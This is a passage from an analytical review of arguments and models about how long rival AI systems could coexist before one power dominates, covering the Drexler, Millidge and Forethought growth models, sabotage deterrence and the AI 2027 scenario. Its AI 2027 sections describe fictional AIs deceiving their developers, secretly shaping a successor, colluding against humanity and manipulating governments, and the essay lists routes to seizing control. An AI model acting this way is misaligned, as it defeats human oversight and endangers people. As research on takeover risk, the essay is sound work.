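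| How the power values resources | Loser still gets 10% of the larger total | Loser keeps only what it has today |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling is worth the same | 73% | 92% |
| Every unit is worth the same | 50% | 56% |

The 73% would be the same even if resources didn't grow. Abundance strongly discourages war, but only if the loser also misses out on the growth. Drexler believes that no one can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race, because rivals may have secret abilities and nobody knows how a conflict between AI systems would go. If he is right, few powers could be 92% sure of winning. But a power that valued every unit of resources equally would fight at slightly better than even odds, and Bostrom feared that an AI might have such goals.

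Drexler admits that abundance gives rivals a motive to cooperate but does not make them safe from one another. For safety, he relies on effective defences and on what he calls structured transparency, which lets rivals check for specific threats without seeing everything. For example, software might remove secrets from a document, limit the questions inspectors can ask, or require several parties to approve a search.

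Drexler describes all this as an analysis of what would have to happen for things to go well, not a prediction. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic essay, says he leaves important questions underexplored, including how concentrated the economy would become and how a world with such capable AI could fail. An estimate of how long a multipolar world would last would need to answer both.

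### Takahashi's ecosystem

Koichi Takahashi, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, looks for physical reasons why no AI would pull far ahead. His paper *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023, first published in Japanese in 2018) describes four possible futures. One is a singleton, and in another AI never learns to operate without human instructions. The other two have many powerful systems. In the "multipolar" scenario, treaties or other outside pressures hold AI back, so a singleton remains technically possible. In the "ecosystem" scenario, AI systems reach a limit before any of them can dominate. They come to depend on one another, and people depend on them so heavily that nobody can switch them off, as is already true of power grids and the internet.

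Takahashi sets a high standard for a decisive strategic advantage, requiring an AI to have an effective answer to every move an opponent could make. He lists six constraints that could keep an AI from meeting it. They concern its autonomy, its ability to redesign itself, the energy that computing requires, the time needed to improve hardware, the difficulty of outguessing rivals, and the distance between its parts.

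The energy constraint is weaker than it may appear. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and Takahashi estimates from this that each calculation on an ordinary digital computer must use at least roughly 10⁻¹⁸ joules. He estimates that the human brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on about 10 watts. A machine at the physical limit could do as many on a hundredth of a watt, which would make it about a thousand times as efficient as the brain.

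His argument about rivals is better. To outwit an opponent, an agent has to predict the opponent's moves, and the computing required often grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If every move allows ten replies, looking one move further ahead takes ten times as much computing. An agent with a thousand times its rival's computing power would therefore see only three moves further. An AI with parts on opposite sides of the Earth also can't react as a whole in less than about 0.07 seconds, the time light takes to travel halfway round the planet, but a local rival can.

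But an agent with a thousand times the computing power might also acquire a thousand times as many factories or drones. Takahashi's argument about prediction depends on the agents having roughly similar amounts of matter and energy, which might not last if one of them grew faster.

He assumes at the outset that inventions spread "after a certain time" and that imbalances of power return to an equilibrium "after a certain amount of time". These assumptions are vague about timing and already favour coexistence. He allows one exception, which he calls a frozen accident, in which an agent might gain a large but temporary lead by luck and use it to secure a permanent one before the others catch up. The longer the others take to catch up, the more time a lucky leader has to do this. A long-lived ecosystem would also give such accidents more opportunities to happen.

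### A significant amount of time

In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) considers a world in which several AI systems have different goals and none can destroy or control another. Before beginning the argument, Wu assumes that this situation would be stable for "a significant amount of time", but does not claim that it would last "for eternity". Wu does not say how long a significant amount of time would be.

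Most of the argument consists of replies to Bostrom. A leading AI may run into diminishing returns, which would let the others catch up. It may not know about every competitor, since some could be working in secret. Even a large lead has to last long enough for the leader to use it. If one AI starts breaking into another's computers, the second may find a way to resist before the first has full control.

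Wu's best example is nuclear fission. German chemists discovered it in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945, and the United States did not control the world even then. Rivals can use such a delay to make the same discovery. They also need only enough power to resist the leader, which Wu thinks usually takes less time to acquire than the power to dominate. Wu concedes that Europeans with better ships and guns conquered peoples who had neither, so the delay does not always save the weaker side. The delay might also be much shorter than six and a half years if AI did the engineering.

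Wu offers another argument, that energy needs would slow a leader down. Wu estimates that the 2016 version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, used more than 164,000 watts, while a human brain uses about 20. But by 2017 AlphaGo's successor was playing much better on a single machine with four specialised chips. Energy may still limit how many copies a leader can run, but this comparison is weak evidence of how long that limit would hold it back.

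### Millidge's case for many AIs

In his January 2026 essay on AI monotheism and polytheism, the AI researcher Beren Millidge said he thought a world with many AIs was more likely than a world under one. He reasoned that for one AI to dominate, it would have to improve itself many times over before its closest competitor could begin to do the same.

The leader's advantage depends on its head start and on how quickly its abilities double. With a head start of three months, an AI that doubled its abilities every week would be about 8,000 times as capable as its rival had been at the start. If each doubling took three months, it would be only twice as capable. Millidge observed that training a new model seemed to take three to six months, so a leader in a close race would complete very few rounds of training. Adding computing power is also slow, because it requires chips and power stations that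 take people months or years to build.

He also suspected that returns to intelligence are weak, meaning that each improvement helps less than the last in producing the next. The leader's advantage would then shrink even if nobody copied it. Suppose an AI's rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of its ability, and the leader starts three months early. When the second AI has been improving for three months, the leader is four times as capable. That ratio falls to about 1.6 after a year and 1.1 after five years.

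Millidge's evidence for weak returns is indirect, because it doesn't measure how much faster a better model would do research. He notes that developers have to multiply their resources for each equal reduction in a model's errors, and that training methods have improved at a fairly steady rate while the field has grown rapidly. He acknowledged that his reasoning treats AI as if it were automating today's companies. An AI that learned new skills as it worked might improve much faster than one that had to train a successor.

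A leader would also need time to turn intelligence into control. Millidge thought a cyberattack on competing laboratories would be quickest, and a biological attack on their staff might take weeks or months. Winning elections or buying up the world's computing power would probably take too long in a close race.

If nobody won quickly, he expected the others to unite against the leader. He drew on strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which a larger empire grows faster and, against computer opponents, eventually overwhelms the rest in most games. Human players see this coming and form alliances, and the game tends to settle into two evenly matched blocs. A leading AI might likewise be able to defeat any one rival but not several together.

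Millidge's estimates of duration depend on his assumptions. He expected the period of alliances to last "a fairly long time" unless growth were extremely fast, and thought the balance could "persist indefinitely" with diminishing returns. He considered a singleton very unlikely "over the medium term" if no AI won at the start. He did not give any of these estimates in years, and he called confident prediction on the subject foolhardy.

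### Millidge's case for a single mind

By contrast, Millidge argued in a September 2026 essay that AI may be heading towards a "supermind", which would absorb other minds or create specialised ones to serve it. Human brains can exchange information only slowly, through speech and writing, so each person needs a complete set of mental abilities. AI systems could merge much more easily than people because they could share parts of their minds directly, and borrow a skill as a program uses code from a library.

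He began with the reasons for diversity in nature, where no species takes over everything, partly because success makes further success harder. A predator that becomes too good at hunting runs short of prey, and the surviving prey evolve better defences. Strong competition can stabilise a mixture of species.

This protection fails if greater intelligence is an advantage in every situation. A more intelligent AI could then copy any strategy of a less intelligent one and add some of its own. It could fill every role with specialists under its control, much as a body contains many kinds of cell that can't live alone. Whether it would do so depends on whether independent minds provide a benefit that it can't reproduce inside itself, which Millidge called the internalization gap.

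However, intelligence may not be enough to gain power. Millidge pointed out that someone more intelligent than the American president could copy everything the president does and still no one would obey them. Existing holders of power might therefore keep it for some time. He also repeated that an alliance could prevent a single winner if enough different AI systems existed at the start.

One of Millidge's reasons for changing his emphasis also affects Drexler's argument. Millidge had once expected AI to become more specialised, but he now thought events had convincingly refuted this, because large general systems had become more dominant as they improved. In June 2025, Drexler was still arguing in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that AI was moving towards comprehensive specialisation, in which even being a generalist is a specialised role. They may both be right about the technology, since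 one general model can fill thousands of narrow roles. But if the same model fills them all, its owner has less need for other people's models.

The two essays don't strictly contradict each other, because the first is mostly about whether one AI could defeat the rest soon after it appears, and the second is about where competition leads in the end. Only very large distances would keep minds apart. Millidge noted that empires in the age of sail held together although messages took months, while light reaches the outer planets in hours. He saw nothing that would in principle prevent a merger within the solar system.

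An alliance can protect its members from conquest, but it gives them no reason to refuse a merger that would benefit them all. The members of each bloc in his first essay could therefore merge into a supermind, and if two of these superminds remained evenly matched, the world would still be multipolar. He did not estimate whether or when one would absorb the other.

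## How quickly could one leader pull away from the rest?

Millidge did not estimate when one supermind would absorb another. Other writers have described how a leader might pull ahead in enough detail for a reader to calculate a date, though few of them calculated one themselves.

### A change that happens only once

Bostrom suggested that a singleton might never end once it formed. Benjamin Ross Hoffman's essay *Paths to singleton* assumes this and concludes that only the fastest feasible route to a singleton matters. For example, if one power could conquer the world within five years or buy most of it within fifty, the conquest would come first and the purchase would never take place.

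The simplest way to estimate this is to assume that the chance of the rivals consolidating is the same every year. If that chance were 10%, a multipolar world would last 10 years on average, but it would have even odds of ending within about 6.6 years. The average is longer because a few such worlds would last a very long time, with about one in eight surviving for at least 20 years.

Adding a slow route to a singleton, with a 1% chance each year, would shorten the median only from 6.6 years to 6.0. Blocking the fast route and leaving only the slow one would lengthen it to 69 years. Anyone who wants a multipolar world to last therefore has to find and block the fastest route.

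The 10% is invented, and a real chance is unlikely to stay constant. If it began at 10% and halved every year, the rivals would have about an 81% chance of never consolidating. The chance could also vary because, as Hoffman argues, it depends on what people foresee. If creating a singleton is feasible but takes extraordinary effort, no one chasing short-term gains will do it, but a power that saw the possibility might, either to rule the world or to stop someone else from doing so.

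### Steady growth and accelerating growth

A leader might not need to attack anyone, because its economy could grow until the others no longer mattered. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader starts with 60% of world output and grows at 15% a year, while everyone else together starts with 40% and grows at 10%. Suppose also that the multipolar world ends when the leader reaches 99% of world output.

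With steady exponential growth, the ratio between the two has to rise from 1.5 to 99, a 66-fold increase. At a continuous rate of 5% a year, this takes ln(66)/0.05, or about 84 years. If both sides grew at the same rate, the leader would stay at 60%.

Growth might instead speed up as an economy gets larger. A simple equation for this is dY/dt = 0.1Y², where Y is output and t is time in years. If the rest of the world starts with an output of 1 and the leader with 1.5, they again begin by growing at 10% and 15% a year. But this time the leader reaches 99% in about 6.6 years. (The match with the 6.6-year median above is a coincidence.)

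| Year | Leader's share, steady growth | Leader's share, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 64% | 66% |
| 5 | 66% | 75% |
| 6 | 67% | 86% |
| 6.6 | 68% | 99% |

An observer could hardly tell the two cases apart for the first three years. Most of the change comes in the last year and a half.

In the accelerating case, the rest of the world follows the same path as the leader, always three years and four months behind. The leader's share rises only because faster growth turns that same delay into a larger gap in output, so its final share depends on how fast growth eventually gets. The equation implies infinite output within seven years, which is impossible, so growth would have to level off. If it levelled off at one doubling a year, the leader would end up about ten times as large as the rest and stay at 91% of world output. To reach 99%, its economy would have to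 double about every six months.

### A country that outgrows the world

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, applies the idea of accelerating growth to real countries. As in Hanson's emulation economy, machines that did both mental and physical work would let a country turn extra output into extra workers. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

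On this argument the largest economy wins, but countries that trade with each other can act as one economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it tried to outgrow everyone else alone, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull ahead without trading with the rest. Forethought thinks the leader in AI could plausibly get there. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise relative to other countries would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

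Cutting off trade would be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips by itself. Forethought imagines a sudden break that reduces everyone's output to a third. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, and one that doubled every week would recover in 11 days. A government might well accept that loss in exchange for permanent dominance, or threaten to cut off trade to negotiate better terms.

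Forethought considers copying a more serious obstacle. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. Competing American companies would therefore sell, for example, advice to a German manufacturer on how to build robots in its existing factories, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop American companies from making some of their most profitable sales. Forethought thinks the government might do this if a small group had seized power, or if an American-led alliance extended its controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries.

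The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which made some countries grow much faster than others. But the American policy it describes seeks dominance partly by exporting technology. Those exports would help other countries learn the technology, which the leading country in Forethought's scenario has to prevent.

An alliance that outgrew the rest of the world would not become a singleton unless its members bound themselves together. They might also turn on each other, as in Bostrom's group of a hundred. If 51 of 100 equal economies outgrew the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could outgrow the other 25. After seven such rounds, two equal parties would remain, and neither could outgrow the other. Forethought doubts that the prospect of such splits would stop an alliance whose members shared an ideology or could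 make binding commitments. A single country's government could prevent its own economy from splitting in this way.

Outgrowth might not last either. A leader with 90% of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology, and the others could then catch up. Hoffman's assumption that nothing can undo a singleton would then be wrong, unless the leader had also used its advantage to suppress its rivals. Forethought suggests that the leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Even if each country claimed these resources only in proportion to its output, the leader would keep its 90%.

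Forethought's calculation for a single company implies a date, though Forethought gives none for a country. The company first gains a monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories. It then has nine months to overtake the rest of the world's physical capital, worth about $400 trillion, before a competitor catches up. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

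In this example a company would outgrow the world within nine months, not counting the time needed to acquire the monopoly and the first trillion. Forethought originally expected slower growth, with physical capital doubling only about once a year after human-level AI arrived. At that rate the company would need almost nine years, even if no one else built anything. Forethought later decided that the fast case was more plausible than it had thought, because a burst of improvement in AI software might come first. A government would also have strong reasons to intervene, which the calculation leaves out.

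### Thirty years ahead

A lead in technology might decide a war long before the leader had most of the world's output. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, began with Christiano's remark that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo estimated a 30% or greater chance that one project would become able to take over the world even in Christiano's gradual takeoff, in which output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. People often cite that gradual takeoff as a reason to expect many rivals.

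He argued from military history that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Germany in 1939, for instance, might have had about a 90% chance against the entire world of 1910. If progress became 10 times as fast, a lead of three years would be worth as much as those 30 years. If it became 100 times as fast, a lead of less than four months would be enough.

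No country got that far ahead during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo attributed this to a whole economy leaking many more secrets than one company does. England tried to keep its new machines to itself, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the plans out. An AI company would have fewer secrets to protect, and would need to protect them for only a few years. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, even though it had spies inside the Manhattan Project.

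In Kokotajlo's story, the leading AI companies stop publishing their discoveries but continue to use everyone else's. One of them starts a year ahead, but leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. But if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as in the industrial era, six months equals only five to 50 years. The company would meet his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

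He later found a more serious error and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A company with 90 secret ideas is three years ahead if its closest rival discovers 30 ideas a year. If AI then lets the rival discover 300 a year, the same 90 ideas give the company a lead of less than four months.

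Kokotajlo compared the companies to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. In the accelerating example above, the leader's advantage over the rest of the world also grows while the time lag stays the same. Kokotajlo likened public research to a strong wind behind both cars. If both companies owe most of their progress to it, the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

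Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He abandoned the argument behind his 30% estimate but did not give a new number. He still thought one company might win if it did about 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A commenter suggested that leaks and spying, which depend on people, would speed up less than research. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would help enough.

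### Attack before the rival can defend itself

An AI that attacked its rivals directly could end a multipolar world much sooner than one that outgrew them. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models this case with three lengths of time. The lag is how long after the first AI the second AI starts its takeoff. The attack time is how long the first AI needs to plan and carry out an attack once it is capable of one, and the defence time is how long the second AI needs to protect itself. The first AI wins if its attack time is shorter than the lag plus the defence time.

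In this model, the length of the takeoff doesn't affect the result, because both AIs take equally long to go through it. Acceleration during the takeoff doesn't matter either, though Bostrom had argued that it helps the leader, because timing alone determines whether an attack succeeds, however capable the attacker is.

In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the average lag is 60 days, an attack takes about six days and a defence about three (they don't name the unit for attack and defence times, but days fit their discussion). The first AI is then almost certain to win. In another example, the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence three, and the first AI's chance of winning is 0.3%. Increasing that lag to 30 days would raise the chance to about 75%.

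The model also implies how long the two AIs would coexist. If the attack comes before the second AI has finished its takeoff, they never coexist. If it comes while the second AI is still preparing its defence, they coexist for less than the time needed to prepare one, which is about three days in these examples. If the defence is ready in time, they coexist indefinitely.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that one completed defence stops every later attack, so a multipolar world that lasts more than three days lasts forever. Computer security has not worked that way so far, since attackers keep finding new flaws and defenders keep repairing them. A contest of that kind could end after any length of time.

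Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to take less time than defences and less time than the lag. In computer security, small investments tend to favour the attacker. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, there is only a 1% chance that they find the same one. Larger investments may favour the defender, who can eventually find and repair nearly all the flaws.

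Additional rivals make a singleton less likely, because an attacker has to defeat every one of them. If it had an independent 90% chance of defeating each of five rivals, it would have a 59% chance of defeating them all. An AI that didn't know whether it was in the lead would also have more reason to defend itself than to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the AIs can't bargain, because the leader could take a concession and attack anyway. They acknowledge that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep its word, which would favour coexistence.

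### What narrows a lead

A company with the best AI usually wants to sell it, and selling it helps competitors. Hoffman points out that even if the company keeps its methods secret, a rich rival could rent the most intelligent system available and use it to build its own. Forethought adds that customers can train new models on the answers they receive. Even an announcement can reveal a lot. When OpenAI published a graph showing that its o1 model improved if it spent more computing power on each answer, other companies found it much easier to build something similar.

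Followers can also move faster because they know what works, while the leader has to explore many approaches, most of which fail. Diminishing returns may slow the leader too. Hoffman gives the example of a specialist who can save a restaurant half a cent per sale, whom a single restaurant couldn't afford to hire but a chain with thousands of branches could. Similarly, a further improvement in the leader's AI may not be worth the cost until the economy has grown, while its rivals still gain from catching up. Diminishing returns won't slow the leader in this way if better AI is always the most profitable investment.

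A rival can quickly close the gap by stealing the leader's newest model, but the gap reopens when the leader builds its next one. A rival that did this once a year would never be more than a year behind. However, a year would be an enormous lead if abilities doubled every month, as Hanson expected output to do among emulations. Leaks may also become rarer as AI takes over research, because fewer people would know anything worth leaking.

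Companies stay closer together as long as they can all buy the same chips. A leader with better software could earn more from each chip and outbid everyone else for new ones, which Forethought describes as one way for a company to turn a temporary lead into a monopoly. The leader could also stop publishing and selling, as in Kokotajlo's story, if investors or a government paid its costs. Copying and trade therefore do the least to hold back a leader that has decided to pull away and has the money to do it.

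### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals that can't keep up with a leader may still be able to slow it down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. If every state expected this response, none would try to build a superintelligence alone.

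Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, hope the standoff will hold off destabilising projects "for some years", rather than decades, until states can move to a kind of deterrence that is easier to verify. This vague timeframe is how long they want the arrangement to work, not a prediction of how long rivalry itself would last.

Deterrence needs a red line that others can see a state crossing. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at fully automated AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors without human help. One of their critics, David Abecassis, argues that such research might produce a superintelligence within days or weeks. They answer that most projections range from months to years. If spies took two months to notice the research and their government took another month to act, the response would come in time to stop a superintelligence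 that took a year to develop, but not one that took six weeks.

Other critics doubt that states could monitor rivals' AI projects well enough. This is the main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a victim might not know who had attacked it and might be unable to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their scheme doesn't depend on retaliation, because its purpose is to stop a project before it succeeds. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the arrangement is stable only if each side can watch and sabotage the other, but states could improve both abilities.

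A more basic problem is that sabotage may only cause delay. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that developers can restore a version of a model saved before the attack. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly.

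The effect of attacks on a multipolar world depends on how much work each one destroys. Suppose a project needs 12 months of successful work to give its owner control of the world, and rivals have a fixed chance of disrupting it each month. The table shows how long the project would take on average.

| Chance of disruption each month | Each attack costs one month's work | Each attack sends the project back to the start |
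|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 months | 25 months |
| 30% | 17 months | About 20 years |

If MIRI is right about saved versions, sabotage would give the rivals a few more months. To gain decades, they would have to destroy things that take a long time to replace, such as chip factories. MIRI therefore recommends drawing the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, where inspectors could monitor something visible.

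States could also protect their projects. Today's data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider security at most AI companies remarkably lax. But *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would rest only on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. Deterrence could then fail, and the resulting war could end the multipolar world.

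### The gaps at the end of 2026

So far AI developers have been months apart. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took to match scores that the best proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

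How far open-weight models trail the leading models depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity skills, which matter most in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of test questions and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

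According to the same analysis, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, so it has not been shrinking steadily. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and found open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. That length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but Mozilla also observed that the gap resets with each round of new releases.

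A lead of a few months could be trivial or decisive, depending on the speed of progress. The next table shows how fast progress would have to be for each of these gaps to matter as much as the leads described earlier. For illustration, the table assumes that the follower's whole economy lags by the same amount as its AI and that the lag stays constant.

| Lead | Output would have to double this often for the leader to have 99% | Progress would have to be this much faster than in the industrial era to equal a 30-year lead |
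|---|---|---|
| 93 days | Every 14 days | 118 times |
| 4 months | Every 18 days | 90 times |
| 6.5 months | Every 30 days | 55 times |
| 9 months | Every 41 days | 40 times |

World output now takes more than 20 years to double, so none of these gaps is close to giving anyone economic dominance. A direct attack would need much less acceleration than economic dominance would. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a rival that is 93 days behind and needs three days to prepare a defence survives only if the attack takes more than 96 days.

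The leader's closest rivals are mostly other companies with proprietary models, and they are probably less far behind than the open-weight figures suggest. Mozilla reported that on 1 September 2026 the four highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index were all closed and the next four were open. Wildeford and Delaney judged that the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a country that automated AI research first might leave the other far behind, whatever the gap had been before.

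All these gaps describe past releases, and faster research could shrink or widen them. Suppose, for illustration, that research became seven times as fast. If every company benefited, secret ideas that now give a company a four-month lead would give it only about 17 days. If only the leader benefited, its competitors would need 28 months to match what it did in four. Released models have stayed within months of one another, which suggests that competitors have mostly kept up, but a company that intended to pull away would have good reason not to release its best model.

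## How long do rivals coexist in recent scenarios, polls and markets?

Scenarios give more dates for a multipolar world than any other kind of source, because their writers have to decide what happens in which month. In the best-known one, two rival AI systems coexist for 7 to 21 months before they agree to merge. Rivals last longer in several other scenarios, but most of those end while the rivalry continues. Forecasters on a prediction market have bet on whether there will be one superintelligence or several, which is a different question from how long rivals would coexist.

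### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. China steals one of OpenBrain's models, and by August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind. In September, OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company's researchers soon find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. In October, a committee of managers and officials votes on whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings.

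In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals, and December 2027 is probably the last month when people could have kept control. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, becomes mildly superhuman in early 2028. It recognises what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other against humanity. Each then persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. In 2029 the two governments accept a peace deal the AIs propose and replace both systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

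In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down and reassess. Researchers then catch Agent-4 in a series of lies, so OpenBrain shuts it down, returns to a weaker design whose reasoning people can read, and loses its lead. To compensate, the American president closes the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain and DeepCent are level by December 2027. OpenBrain's Safer-4 becomes superintelligent in April 2028, and DeepCent-2 is superhuman at everything by June. In July, DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 that it cares nothing for China and offers a bargain, which the two AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce. Around 2030, the AIs help to overthrow the Chinese government, and countries join a world government under American control.

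| Event | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have superhuman AI | Early 2028 | June 2028 (level since December 2027) |
| The AIs reach a secret agreement | Early 2028 | July 2028 |
| Consensus-1 replaces them | During 2029 | Over several months from August 2028 |
| One power dominates openly | Mid-2030 | About 2030 |

AI 2027 doesn't state how long its rival AIs coexist, so these durations are implied. In the race ending, the two superhuman AIs coexist for about nine to 21 months before Consensus-1 replaces them. Agent-5 thinks about 200 times as fast as a human, so for it that period would be equivalent to 150 to 350 years of human thought. In the slowdown ending, the rivals coexist for seven months counting from parity to the agreement, but for only about one month counting from when both are superhuman.

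In the race ending, the AIs stop opposing each other almost as soon as the second one becomes superhuman, but the two countries' arms race lasts until 2029, so an outside observer would badly misjudge how long the AIs were rivals. Nothing binds the AIs to their pact before Consensus-1, so the world is still multipolar until then, although its most visible rivalry is largely staged. People have also lost control before DeepCent-2 becomes superhuman, so an estimate that stopped counting at that point would include no period in which two superhuman AIs coexisted.

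The race ending deserves more weight as a forecast because the authors wrote it first, based on what they found most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they then looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point. They also thought AI might advance up to five times faster or slower during 2027 than it does in the story. If the same uncertainty applied to the seven months of the slowdown ending, the rivals could coexist for anywhere from six weeks to almost three years.

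### Why the two systems merge

One reason is that neither AI can be sure of winning a war. In the race ending, DeepCent is about three months behind in November 2027, and the AIs later build a robot economy that doubles in about a year. If both sides followed the same path three months apart, the leader's robot economy would be only about 19% larger. Both countries also have large arsenals by the time of the deal.

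Agent-5 also cares much more about reliability than speed. If it started settling space a few years late, it would forgo only a tiny part of the resources it could eventually reach, but it could lose everything in a war. Its ambitions therefore make it cautious in *AI 2027*, whereas Bostrom had feared that an AI with such ambitions would gamble.

The two AIs also want different things in the slowdown ending. DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth, so it will let Safer-4 do almost anything there in return for resources in space. According to AI 2027's short summary, the American side can get a favourable deal because the Chinese AI is less capable and has less computing power.

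The rivals still need a way to trust each other, and the lack of one was the main obstacle to the treaties Bostrom considered. An appendix to *AI 2027* proposes replacing the parties with a superintelligence built to follow a treaty, instead of relying on their promises. Anyone who can make a superintelligence follow a company's rules can also make one follow a treaty. The two sides would design this AI together, along with chips that can run nothing else, and then replace their old chips at the same pace under international inspection.

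Cheating becomes more dangerous with each computer that is replaced. In the paper's example, a side that breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete has to fight the 30% of its own computers that already obey the treaty, as well as all of its opponent's. The table extends this example to other stages, for two sides that each start with 100 units of computing power.

| Share of chips replaced | Units on the cheater's side | Units against it |
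|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 105 |
| 30% | 70 | 130 |
| 60% | 40 | 160 |

With only 5% of chips replaced, the protection is weak. The paper suggests replacing the most important chips first, so that cheating would have serious consequences even at an early stage. Hidden data centres would also become a problem for their owner, because most of the owner's infrastructure would be required to find and expose them.

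This is a good answer to the problem of trust, but it requires aligning a superintelligence to a chosen goal, which the authors acknowledge nobody can do yet. Each AI would also have to be sure that the other hadn't hidden a flaw in the shared design. If the slightly weaker AI couldn't check the stronger one's work, it might prefer to stay armed.

The timing of the deal in the slowdown ending is harder to explain, because OpenBrain might get better terms by waiting. It has five times DeepCent's computing power, its lead is growing, and American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese progress by 40%. The story's main reason for not waiting is that China might go to war first. If China were less willing to fight, the rivals might coexist for longer and the leader might then win outright.

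Two AIs can also avoid a war without merging. The three programs in Critch's fast story divided up space and remained separate. A border leaves each side free to attack later, so AIs would probably prefer to merge if they had the technique in the appendix, but might have to settle for a border without it.

### What the authors changed later

The team's later work has changed the scenario's start date more than its length. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), AI Futures Project repeats that 2027 is not its median date for superhuman AI. It expects much the same events if the scenario begins in 2030 or 2035, because their course depends more on the speed of takeoff than on its date. A later start therefore doesn't change the implied durations, but a slower takeoff would probably lengthen them.

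This second scenario keeps the 2027 dates but gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind at the start of 2027. DeepCent is more than six months behind until it steals an OpenBrain model. Lifland had admitted that *AI 2027* had a single American leader partly because of when the team began writing it.

In one scenario, having more competitors does not make the rivalry last longer. NeuroMorph and Elaris merge in October 2027, partly out of fear of OpenBrain. In November the president makes OpenBrain sell most of its computing power to the merged company. In about ten months, the field goes from three leading American companies to one dominant company, without any of the three winning the race.

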